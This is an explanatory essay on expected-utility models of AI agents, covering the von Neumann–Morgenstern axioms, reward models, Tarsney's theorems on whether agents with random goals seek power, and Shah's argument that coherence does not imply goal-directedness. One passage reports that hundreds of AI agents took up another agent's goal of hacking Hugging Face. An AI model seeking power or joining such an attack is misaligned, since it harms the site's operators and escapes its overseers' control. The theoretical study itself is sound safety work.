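# Safety questions about AI agents that expected-utility models cannot state or answer

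## What an expected-utility model of an agent contains

Expected-utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility function, which assigns one real number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The agent in the model picks the action with the highest expected utility.

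Much theoretical work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, uses expected-utility models to describe advanced AI agents. Researchers disagree about whether there are questions about AI agents that the theory cannot address, however well it is applied. The answer depends a good deal on the model's few components.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to a house across a river. It can go round by the bridge, which is safe but will certainly make the parcel late. Or it can wade across at the ford, where the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.9 and the current sweeps it away with probability 0.1.

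The three outcomes in the example are on time, late and lost. A lottery is a gamble with known probabilities over outcomes. The ford is a lottery, and the bridge is a trivial one that gives "late" with probability 1. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. If p and q are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, then αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives the agent p with probability α and q otherwise.

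A preference compares two lotteries. The notation p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q but not q ≽ p, the agent strictly prefers p. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written p ~ q. Many economists treat a preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that one option is better, which then explains the choice.

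### The four axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the model. Their answer consists of four conditions, or axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state them like this, for all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both). The agent can compare any two lotteries.
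- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then for some α between 0 and 1, αp + (1 − α)r ~ q. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r if and only if q ≽ r. A part that two gambles share makes no difference to which is better.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. It is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The axiom holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, since the agent will end up doing something, but if a preference is a judgement, the agent may not have made the one the axiom requires. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. The usual defence is that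 an agent with such preferences would pay to trade its way back to what it started with. This is the simplest of the coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break the axioms will accept a sure loss.

Continuity excludes any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death, even though they think they would accept no such risk for $10. A designer might nevertheless want a robot that refuses to accept any chance of injuring a person. Such a robot violates continuity but can satisfy the other three axioms. If it does, a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954, on which Shakerinava and colleagues build, shows that it still has utilities, but each is a list of numbers in which later entries matter only when the earlier ones are tied.

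The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example of choices that violate independence. One ticket is drawn from 100. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is then cut to nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. Only the part that the two options had in common has changed, so the pair of choices violates independence, and no utility function fits both.

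Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for every pair of lotteries,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)·u(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes o and p(o) is the probability that lottery p gives to o. Results of this kind go by the name of representation theorems. The function u is unique up to a choice of scale: any other function that does the job has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point and the size of a degree but agree about which of two gaps is the larger. It follows that no outcome has a utility in any absolute sense, and that one agent's 10 has no fixed relation to another agent's 10.

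The theorem is easy to read backwards. In it the preferences come first, and the numbers summarise them.

### The delivery in numbers

To put numbers on the robot's preferences, we fix the scale by setting u(on time) = 10 and u(lost) = 0. Both values are arbitrary. Continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between "on time" and "lost" that the robot finds exactly as good as a certain late delivery. If that gamble gives "on time" a probability of 0.7, then u(late) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

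The bridge has an expected utility of 7 and the ford has one of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot wades. If rain swells the river and the chance of a safe crossing falls to 0.6, the ford's expected utility drops to 6 and the robot takes the bridge.

Changing the scale of the utilities does not change the agent's choice. Doubling every utility and adding 3 gives 23, 17 and 3 for the three outcomes. At the original odds, the ford still wins, 21 to 17. But raising "late" alone from 7 to 9.5 makes the bridge win, 9.5 to 9, even though the order of the three outcomes is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with an umbrella and a chance of rain. Utilities must represent how far apart the outcomes are, as measured by the risks the agent will run to get one instead of another.

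An expected-utility model does not specify whether the agent's goals are good. A robot that prefers losing parcels to delivering them can satisfy the axioms just as well as a robot with the opposite preference.

The example gives the probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does, but a robot at a real river has to estimate them. In 1954, Leonard Savage addressed this by starting from preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts about the world. Using a longer list of axioms, he derived a utility function and a single probability function that represents the agent's own beliefs.

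### Markov decision processes

So far the robot has made only one choice, but most AI agents act many times. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards, usually model this as a Markov decision process. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines this process by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T, a discount factor γ and a starting state s₀. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The reward function gives a number for each step, and the discount factor, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

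A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Here it is a function π from states to actions, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it earns:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for handing over the parcel at the door and 0 for everything else, and that it hands over the parcel on the third step if it goes by the ford and on the sixth if it goes by the bridge. With γ = 0.9, the bridge is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, about 5.9, and the ford is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.9², about 7.3. With γ = 0.99, the bridge is worth about 9.5 and the ford about 8.8. Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, so the robot takes the safer route by the bridge even though the reward and the river have not changed.

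### Rewards and whole histories

The reward model is a special case of expected-utility theory in which utility is a discounted sum of rewards. In the general theory, an outcome can be the agent's entire history of actions and observations, and utility can be any function of that history.

The difference matters when what the owner wants depends on the past. Suppose the owner wants the robot to come home by the route it took out, whether that was the bridge or the ford. A utility function over histories can assign 1 to every round trip by a single route and 0 to the rest. A reward that depends only on the robot's present position and action cannot express this preference, because the robot can be in the same position on the way home whichever way it went out. An engineer can sometimes fix this by adding the outward route to the state, but the robot then has a bigger state to learn about.

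Shakerinava and colleagues distinguish the two versions by an axiom of memorylessness, which says that what has already happened must not reverse the agent's preferences about what comes next. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms alone allow a sequence of events to have any utility, regardless of the utilities of sequences that overlap with it, so the paper adds memorylessness to derive a reward for each event. The round-trip owner violates this added axiom but satisfies the other four. A constant discount factor requires a still stronger assumption. A proof that no reward function can express a certain task therefore shows a limit of the reward model, which may not be a limit of the full expected-utility model.

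Theorists of very general agents have recently moved towards the full version. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward sum with a utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous. Part of their motive is safety, because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards its makers gave it. The change also raises the question, obscured by the reward sum, of how to interpret those of AIXI's hypotheses that stop making predictions after a finite time. One can interpret the missing predictions as a chance that the agent dies, in which case histories that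 end early need their own utilities, or as ignorance about what follows.

### Three claims about utility functions

Calling an AI system a utility maximiser can be a descriptive, mechanistic or normative claim, and people often present arguments for one of these claims as if they supported another.

The descriptive claim is that an observer could write down probabilities and utilities under which whatever the agent chooses has the highest expected utility. This is the only one of the three claims that a representation theorem addresses. The theorem shows that such probabilities and utilities exist if the agent's preferences obey the axioms.

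The mechanistic claim is that the agent contains representations of utilities and probabilities and uses them to choose. The descriptive claim does not imply this. A robot that follows a lookup table, fording the river when it is low and taking the bridge when it is high, may choose exactly as the model would without containing any utilities. In the comments on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant offers the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, as an example of a system without separate parts for inference and decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers that an agent whose choices fit expected utility also fits other descriptions, in which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximise expected utility. The choices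 alone do not show which description is true. The mechanistic claim does not imply the descriptive one either, since a program can calculate utilities and then, because it runs out of time or has a bug, choose in a way that no utility function fits.

The normative claim is that an agent ought to maximise expected utility, or that engineers ought to build agents that do. How people behave is only weak evidence for or against this claim. Their choices often depart from the theory, as in Allais's example, but a defender can answer that those people are choosing badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that AI research uses utility theory both as a description of the humans whose preferences a system should learn and as the standard for designing and analysing the system itself. It rejects utility theory as a standard and proposes tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent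 only locally and fit no single utility function.

### Why AI safety research took up the model

AI researchers use expected-utility models partly because they inherited them from economics. According to Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, expected utility dominated the economics of individual choice under risk from the early 1950s until 1990, so the theory was already available to AI researchers who wanted machines to decide rationally. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman, who describe their field's aim as a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. He also quotes Hutter's view that every task requiring intelligence is naturally a matter of maximising some expected utility.

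The model is also convenient because it describes an agent's goal separately from how its environment works, which helps when nobody knows the environment well. It can rank two imperfect policies as well as identify the best one. Theorists still use it to define intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures an agent's intelligence by its expected total reward across all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on the simple ones.

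Safety researchers also wanted to reason about systems that did not exist yet, and a coherence argument seemed to let them. If any agent that fails to maximise expected utility will accept trades that guarantee it a loss, and a very capable AI would not accept such trades, then researchers can know the general shape of its behaviour before anyone builds it. Harris, who summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, traces this suggestion to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008. Bales rejects it, along with the hope that knowing an agent maximises expected utility would be enough to predict what it does. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which also argues against utility maximisation, finds that most alignment work still adopts it implicitly.

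## What it means for a framework to be unable to answer a question

Expected-utility theory can settle some questions about agents that nobody has built yet, such as whether an AI agent would tend to seek power if its designers knew nothing about its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that things like survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, and later researchers grouped these things as forms of power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) turned the idea into theorems.

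### Power and random goals

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree with a finite number of branches. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite list of outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow from a given position produces a lottery over those outcomes. Since the agent maximises expected utility, it values a position by the best lottery it can reach from there.

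Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function and assumes very little about how likely each function is. The assumptions are that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function, that no range of utilities has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all the outcomes.

In this model, an agent has more power if it can reach a larger set of lotteries. Suppose the delivery robot can use only the bridge from one position, but either the bridge or the ford from another. A robot with random goals is more likely to choose the position with both routes. It isn't certain to, because the extra route adds nothing if it likes the bridge best. An agent with random goals chooses the larger set with probability 1 if that set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent can then improve on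 the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, without leaving the larger set.

Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

Often neither set contains the other. Tarsney extends some of the results to cases where one set would fit inside the other if the outcomes were swapped around, but proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in general. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of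 the others. An agent that is easy to please might give two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 0.8 if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 if it rules out a bad outcome and 0.6 if it makes the good one more likely. Which position a random agent is likely to choose depends on how common the two types are, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals doesn't know that.

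The answer is therefore a qualified yes. The case is strongest for agents with a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the result might predict rather little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want.

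The proofs require the agent to maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. The proofs also require that the agent's utility function never changes, that the agent is certain of this, and that it cares about final outcomes and not about its own actions as such. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power could turn down even a position that is better in every direction. The proofs also treat the agent's goals as effectively random, which Tarsney doesn't claim about any real AI system, and they rely on the tree for a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities.

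Having power in this sense doesn't have to disadvantage anyone else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

### Four kinds of limit

Other questions about AI agents are out of reach for an expected-utility model, and there are four different ways in which this can happen:

- The model has no terms in which to state the question. An example is how many agents there are when a company runs a thousand copies of one language model with a shared memory.
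- The model fits every possible answer. When a drone sets a pizza down on a motorway, it may have a bad goal, or a good goal and a bad map.
- The model takes the answer as an input. An example is what an AI system will want at the end of its training.
- The model's assumptions exclude the case. An example is an assistant that neither prefers one of two plans nor is indifferent between them, which completeness forbids.

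The drone example comes from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its picture of the world from its behaviour, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour. The problem gets worse if a theorist may also redescribe the outcomes until almost anything the agent does counts as maximising something.

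Extra information can make such a question answerable. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies when observers already know the agent's utility function. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments for a patient, and a hidden condition determines which one works. Experimenters control how often the condition occurs, and raise the frequency until the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments have the same expected utility for the agent, so experimenters who know the utilities can solve for the agent's implicit estimates of what the treatments do. Richens and Everitt show that by repeating this procedure, observers can recover the causal model behind the choices of any agent that performs well enough across many such changes to its environment.

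If a model takes the answer to a question as an input, no experiment within the model can supply that answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that some preferences may strike observers as unethical or lacking in common sense, but that decision theory takes them as given. A different theory has to explain which goals an agent will have. Levine would count a theory that predicted an agent's utility function from its training as an important advance, which implies that nobody has one yet.

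The usual assumptions also exclude limited computing power. An ideal maximiser updates its beliefs perfectly and compares every policy across possible futures, whose number grows exponentially with time. No real machine can do this except in small problems.

### Three versions of the framework, and a test

It also matters which version of the model has the limit. The versions include the reward model and the full expected-utility model, which lets utility depend on the whole history. They also include weakened utility models, which still represent goals with numbers or sets of numbers but drop at least one of the four axioms.

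The owner's preference for a round trip by a single route is a problem only for the reward model. Several earlier theorems on power-seeking also depended on that model, because they assumed that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney dropped this assumption by allowing any utility function over final outcomes.

This suggests that a limit belongs to the framework only if removing it means giving up an axiom or changing what kind of thing the model describes. Adding a variable to the state does neither. Predicting which goals training will produce changes what the model describes, from an agent with goals to a training process. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up axioms. Incomplete preferences violate completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one value to be infinitely greater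 than another, violate continuity. If safety requires them, the full model has a limit that no choice of utility function can remove.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine compares with expected utility, models an agent as a predictor that acts to bring about the observations it prefers. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations. Pursuing this goal is the same as maximising expected utility if log g(x) is the utility of observing x, even though active inference looks like a rival framework.

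The theory also adds a bonus for the information the agent expects to gain. Suppose the robot is equally content with two situations: the river is high and its gauge reads "high", or the river is low and its gauge reads "low". If the robot is already sure which situation it is in, it learns nothing from the gauge. If each has a probability of one half, it learns something, so the bonus makes the mixture better than either situation alone. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as each of them. Expected-utility models therefore cannot represent an agent that values information for its own sake in this way.

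### Small worlds

Leonard Savage himself limited the scope of the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). The book illustrates the method with an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, the three choices have six possible consequences. One is a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

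The method is flexible. If the cook isn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, the method uses four states instead of two. It also treats later decisions as part of the act, so "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is a single choice.

Taken to its conclusion, Savage's expected-utility theory would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life, in full detail and considering every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He recommended applying the theory to small worlds, where someone can list all the relevant states and consequences in advance. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

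Naudé argued in 2023 that expected utility therefore confines AI systems to narrow applications, such as chatbots and search engines, and that worries about alignment may become somewhat less urgent. This description of AI is out of date. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. Two months later, hundreds of agents took up a goal they had got from another AI agent, which was to hack the website Hugging Face.

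The argument would have been bad anyway. If the theory applies only in small worlds, it may predict an agent's behavior poorly in a large one, but that doesn't mean the agent will stay in a small one. A capable agent operating where the best available theory doesn't apply is not reassuring for anyone worried about safety.

How much the restriction matters depends on the reason for it. Savage's own reason is the amount of work that planning takes, and a machine could do more of that work than a person. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that nobody can plan for events that nobody has thought of. Newton could not have allowed for a photon being in two places at once, however long he calculated. The two reasons lead to different views of chess, which Savage gave as an example of a problem too large to plan in full, whereas Binmore counts games as small worlds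 almost by definition.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also excludes problems that are ill-defined from the start. It accepts the theory for risk, where the agent knows all possible states and consequences, and for ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities but could in principle learn them.

Binmore proposes that after an event it had never considered, an agent should keep its probabilities for old events and give each new event a lower and an upper probability. For example, suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. An agent that had only thought about "red" and "not red" would give white a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, and would evaluate bets on white using an average of the two. Binmore describes the resulting theory as quite far from expected utility.

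If that is the right response, then the framework itself cannot handle unforeseen events, whereas a long list of foreseen events only requires more computing power. A formalist can reply that the list should have been longer. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment from the start, so no computable environment is unforeseen, but no physical computer can run AIXI.

For a real agent, someone or something still has to draw up the list of states. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* locates intelligence in this step, since the theory can in principle start from any set of states. Engineers can also put a small world inside a larger system. *Position* (2026) defends Bayesian control of AI agents but would use it only to select actions, for instance by comparing the cost of another call to a software tool with the uncertainty the call is likely to remove.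 The language models that propose the actions can be arbitrarily complicated and opaque.

### The dispute over representation theorems

Even in a small world, what the axioms establish is disputed. Many decision theorists have used representation theorems both to say what degrees of belief and utilities are and to show that agents ought to maximise expected utility. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can't do either.

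Their basic complaint is that a description can fit an agent without being true of it, as the robot with the lookup table illustrated. Suppose Sherlock Holmes swaps his beliefs and desires for those of his enemy Moriarty but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer represent what he believes and desires.

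A defender could insist that the numbers in the theorem do describe what people believe and want. If this is a claim about psychology, a lot of evidence contradicts it. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. The defender could instead make the claim true by definition. But then anyone who has beliefs and utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so there is no point in advising them to do it.

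The argument about what agents ought to do has a similar gap. If an agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, then its choices ought to fit those of some expected-utility maximiser, but that maximiser need not share the agent's preferences. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him. He can pour it down the sink and still meet this standard, as long as the rest of his behaviour fits that of someone who objects to drinking.

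The philosopher David Christensen tried to link an agent's preferences to its degrees of belief with an extra rule: an agent should prefer to stake a prize on whichever event it thinks more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this rule fixes only the order of the agent's degrees of belief. Replacing each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 keeps events in the same order, but it turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.75 into 2, and these numbers break the laws of probability. The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepts that only the order is real, but then it makes no sense for someone to think one thing *much* more likely than another, which people plainly do.

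*From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) repeats the complaint that Savage's argument doesn't show that the expectation it derives expresses the agent's beliefs. These objections don't refute decision theory. Meacham and Weisberg want its defenders to rely on psychology for claims about how people choose, and on considered judgements about cases for claims about how people should choose.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, offers a different foundation. He starts with probabilities and utilities and works out which preferences an agent ought to have. His first principle is dominance, which requires an agent to prefer an act that has a better outcome in every state. He then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent between two acts. An agent that should prefer some act to one of two equally good acts should also prefer it to the other.

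Suppose that act A gives a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while act C gives 4 either way. Neither act dominates the other, but both can be compared with an act B that gives 5 either way. A is better than B by 5 on heads and worse by 5 on tails, and the two outcomes are equally likely, so the agent should be indifferent between A and B. Since B dominates C, the agent should prefer A to C. Ranking the acts by expected utility gives the same result, since A has an expected utility of 5 and C has 4.

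With numerical probabilities and utilities, this procedure recovers every preference that expected utility implies between acts of finite value. It also works without a full set of these numbers, and can then leave some pairs of acts unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood. Someone who thinks the usual choices in Allais's example are reasonable might also be able to change the rule about trade-offs without rebuilding the whole theory.

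Easwaran's approach gives a reason to maximise expected utility that avoids the gap in the older argument, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the orthodox view is wrong. The approach can't be used to discover an agent's goals, because it starts from the agent's utilities. To apply it to an AI system with unknown goals, researchers would have to find those goals by some other means.

### Whether success carries over to other questions

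Expected-utility theory works well for many problems, but that doesn't show it will work for new ones. Binmore compares this with the history of geometry. A Greek who measured triangles on the ground would have found that their angles add up to almost exactly 180 degrees. The angles of a triangle that covers a large part of the globe add up to far more, but the Greek could not have learned this by measuring small triangles, however many he tried.

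Experiments with urns like the one above are a less clear-cut example. Subjects usually prefer a bet on red, whose probability they know, to a bet on black, and expected-utility theory has trouble explaining the pattern of their choices. Binmore and others found this pattern much less often when the set-up was closer to a small world, in particular when subjects had little reason to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. Even then, the theory performed reasonably well only after researchers had screened out subjects who failed some other test of rationality. So its success depends on the kind of agent as well as the kind of problem. Naudé suggests that AI systems pass this screening automatically because they aren't human, but this claim needs to be tested.

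Failure doesn't automatically carry over either. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Leonard Savage's son, Sam Savage, agrees that it is naive to model an economy like a game of dice. But he thinks someone who wants to build an airliner should start with a paper plane, which flies, rather than a plastic model that only looks right.

A framework's success on one question is evidence about another to the extent that both meet the same conditions. Tarsney's theorems apply to survival and information because both enlarge the set of lotteries that an agent can reach. The theorems assume random goals from the start, so they are not evidence about which goals training will produce. The lack of a theory about where goals come from is no objection to the theorems, but it leaves open whether any real AI system is the kind of agent they describe.

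## Whether calling an agent a utility maximiser predicts what it will do

An observer who knows only that an AI system maximises expected utility can predict almost nothing about what it will do, because the theory puts no limit on what utility may depend on. Whatever an agent does, it could be maximising a utility function that depends on its own actions. Tarsney's theorems about power avoid this problem by leaving out agents that care about their own actions.

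The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned this into an objection to a common argument about AI risk. According to that argument, people won't be able to catch a very capable AI system making incoherent choices, so it will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

### The twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, answers with two premises and a conclusion:

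- Any behaviour maximises some utility function.
- Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
- So an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

"Goal-directed" has roughly its everyday meaning here: the behaviour seems to aim at something. Shah gives no formal definition.

A simple construction shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the agent's next action, and define

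U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over a fixed number of steps, an agent that follows the policy earns 1 point at every step, which is the most it could earn. A robot that only twitches earns 10 points over ten steps, whereas one that twitches for seven steps and then spends three fetching a parcel earns 7. By this standard, the robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser. Chance events make no difference, because the points depend on what the robot does, not on what happens next.

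Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the same result for Markov decision processes. Any policy that assigns one action to each state is optimal if the reward is 1 for the action the policy assigns in each state and 0 for every other action, so even the reward model fits every policy of this kind.

The twitching robot also supports the claim that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that works through a list of random actions. It's hard to see what any of them is trying to achieve, or how anyone could money-pump them.

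One might object that these agents are stupid, while the argument about risk concerns intelligent ones. Shah replies that the robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its twitching. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but then the reason to expect goals comes from facts about what people build, which the axioms don't include.

The same applies to the warning that a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The error results only in a sore toe. A small error leads to catastrophe only if the utility function concerns something much more general, such as what people value about their lives, and an agent pursues it competently.

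Shah expects a system that contains an explicit utility function and uses it to choose will usually behave in a goal-directed way. An explicit function has to be fairly simple, and he thinks simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. But the axioms don't settle whether a system works this way, because that depends on its internal mechanism.

### What counts as an outcome

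The construction works only if utility is allowed to depend on actions and histories. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether to allow this, mainly because of apparent counterexamples to their axioms.

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who is offered a small and a medium slice of cake and takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, no single ranking fits both choices, since the guest first picks small over medium and then medium over small. But perhaps the guest is being polite and never takes the largest slice. If the outcomes are "the largest slice" and "the next-to-largest slice", one ranking fits both choices, since the guest prefers the next-to-largest slice each time.

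Allais's example can be treated the same way. Someone who turns down a certain $2,400 and then draws the one losing ticket gets nothing and feels a good deal of regret. Let $2,500 have a utility of 100, $2,400 a utility of 96, nothing without regret 0, and nothing with regret −50. In the original choice, the certain $2,400 is worth 96 and the gamble is worth 0.33 × 100 + 0.66 × 96 − 0.01 × 50 = 95.86. In the other choice, 34 tickets for $2,400 are worth 32.64 and 33 tickets for $2,500 are worth 33. With these utilities, people who make the usual choices, the certain $2,400 and the 33 tickets for $2,500, maximise expected utility.

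Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescribing outcomes often saves an axiom by making it empty. Once the slices are redescribed, the guest's two sets of options no longer overlap, so a rule about choosing consistently from overlapping sets doesn't apply to them. Baccelli and Mongin ask defenders to develop each redescription into a proper theory. When they do this for Allais's example, using existing theories of regret and disappointment, the result either keeps the axiom or reproduces the usual choices, but not both. Redescription does better with bets on an urn whose contents are partly unknown, where it redescribes the possible states of the world as well as the outcomes.

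Some philosophers accept redescribing outcomes within limits. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects even this limit. Suppose someone prefers banknotes with even serial numbers and pays a cent to swap an odd one for an even one. If her preference is irrational, the two notes have the same utility under Broome's rule, so paying for the swap violates expected utility theory. Schwarz would say that she does what she ought to do given what she wants, and that the irrationality lies in what she wants.

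Schwarz also denies that freely redescribing outcomes is ad hoc. Any model has to specify what its outcomes are, and "everything that would be the case if the agent chose this act" is at least as natural a choice as "the goods the agent ends up with". He thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists let utility depend only on material goods because they want to predict what consumers buy, while philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs, whatever the goals are. The philosophers' model makes no predictions about behaviour, and Schwarz thinks it shouldn't.

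This is a good defence of expected utility as a theory of rational choice, but not as a way to predict behaviour. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) say they think representation theorems can still be useful to economists who want to predict behaviour, but describe them as "no more than equivalence results". If the axioms are compatible with almost any behaviour, so is the equivalent description in terms of utilities.

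People who discuss AI sometimes use the economists' successes to support the philosophers' model. In the forum thread *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant asks what observation could count against the von Neumann–Morgenstern model itself. Another answers that the theory has sometimes predicted the economy as no other theory could. But the versions that made those predictions restrict what people care about. If outcomes can include anything, every agent is a maximiser, and the model yields predictions only when outcomes are restricted. Someone arguing about AI risk therefore can't use the unrestricted version to show that an AI system will be a maximiser and the restricted version to show that maximisers are dangerous.

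### Limiting utility to states of the world

The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. Suppose the robot can twitch or keep still, and each twitch returns its arm to the same position and uses a little battery charge. If only the arm and the battery count, the twitching robot can't be maximising utility unless it likes low batteries or doesn't care about them. An observer who assumes that charge is worth having can therefore conclude that the robot isn't a maximiser. But neither that assumption nor the restriction to momentary states is among the axioms.

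The restriction is also easy to avoid. If the snapshot includes a log of everything the robot has done, utility can depend on the whole history again. If the snapshot omits the past, utility can't depend on some things people care about, such as whether the robot came home by the route it took out. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

An agent whose utility depends on its own actions can be more useful than the twitching robot. One program might trade shares for profit by any means available. A second program could get a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would make a legal trade, 1 for making no trade whenever the first would break the law, and 0 for anything else. The second program would make the same legal trades as the first but wouldn't commit fraud, however much money was at stake.

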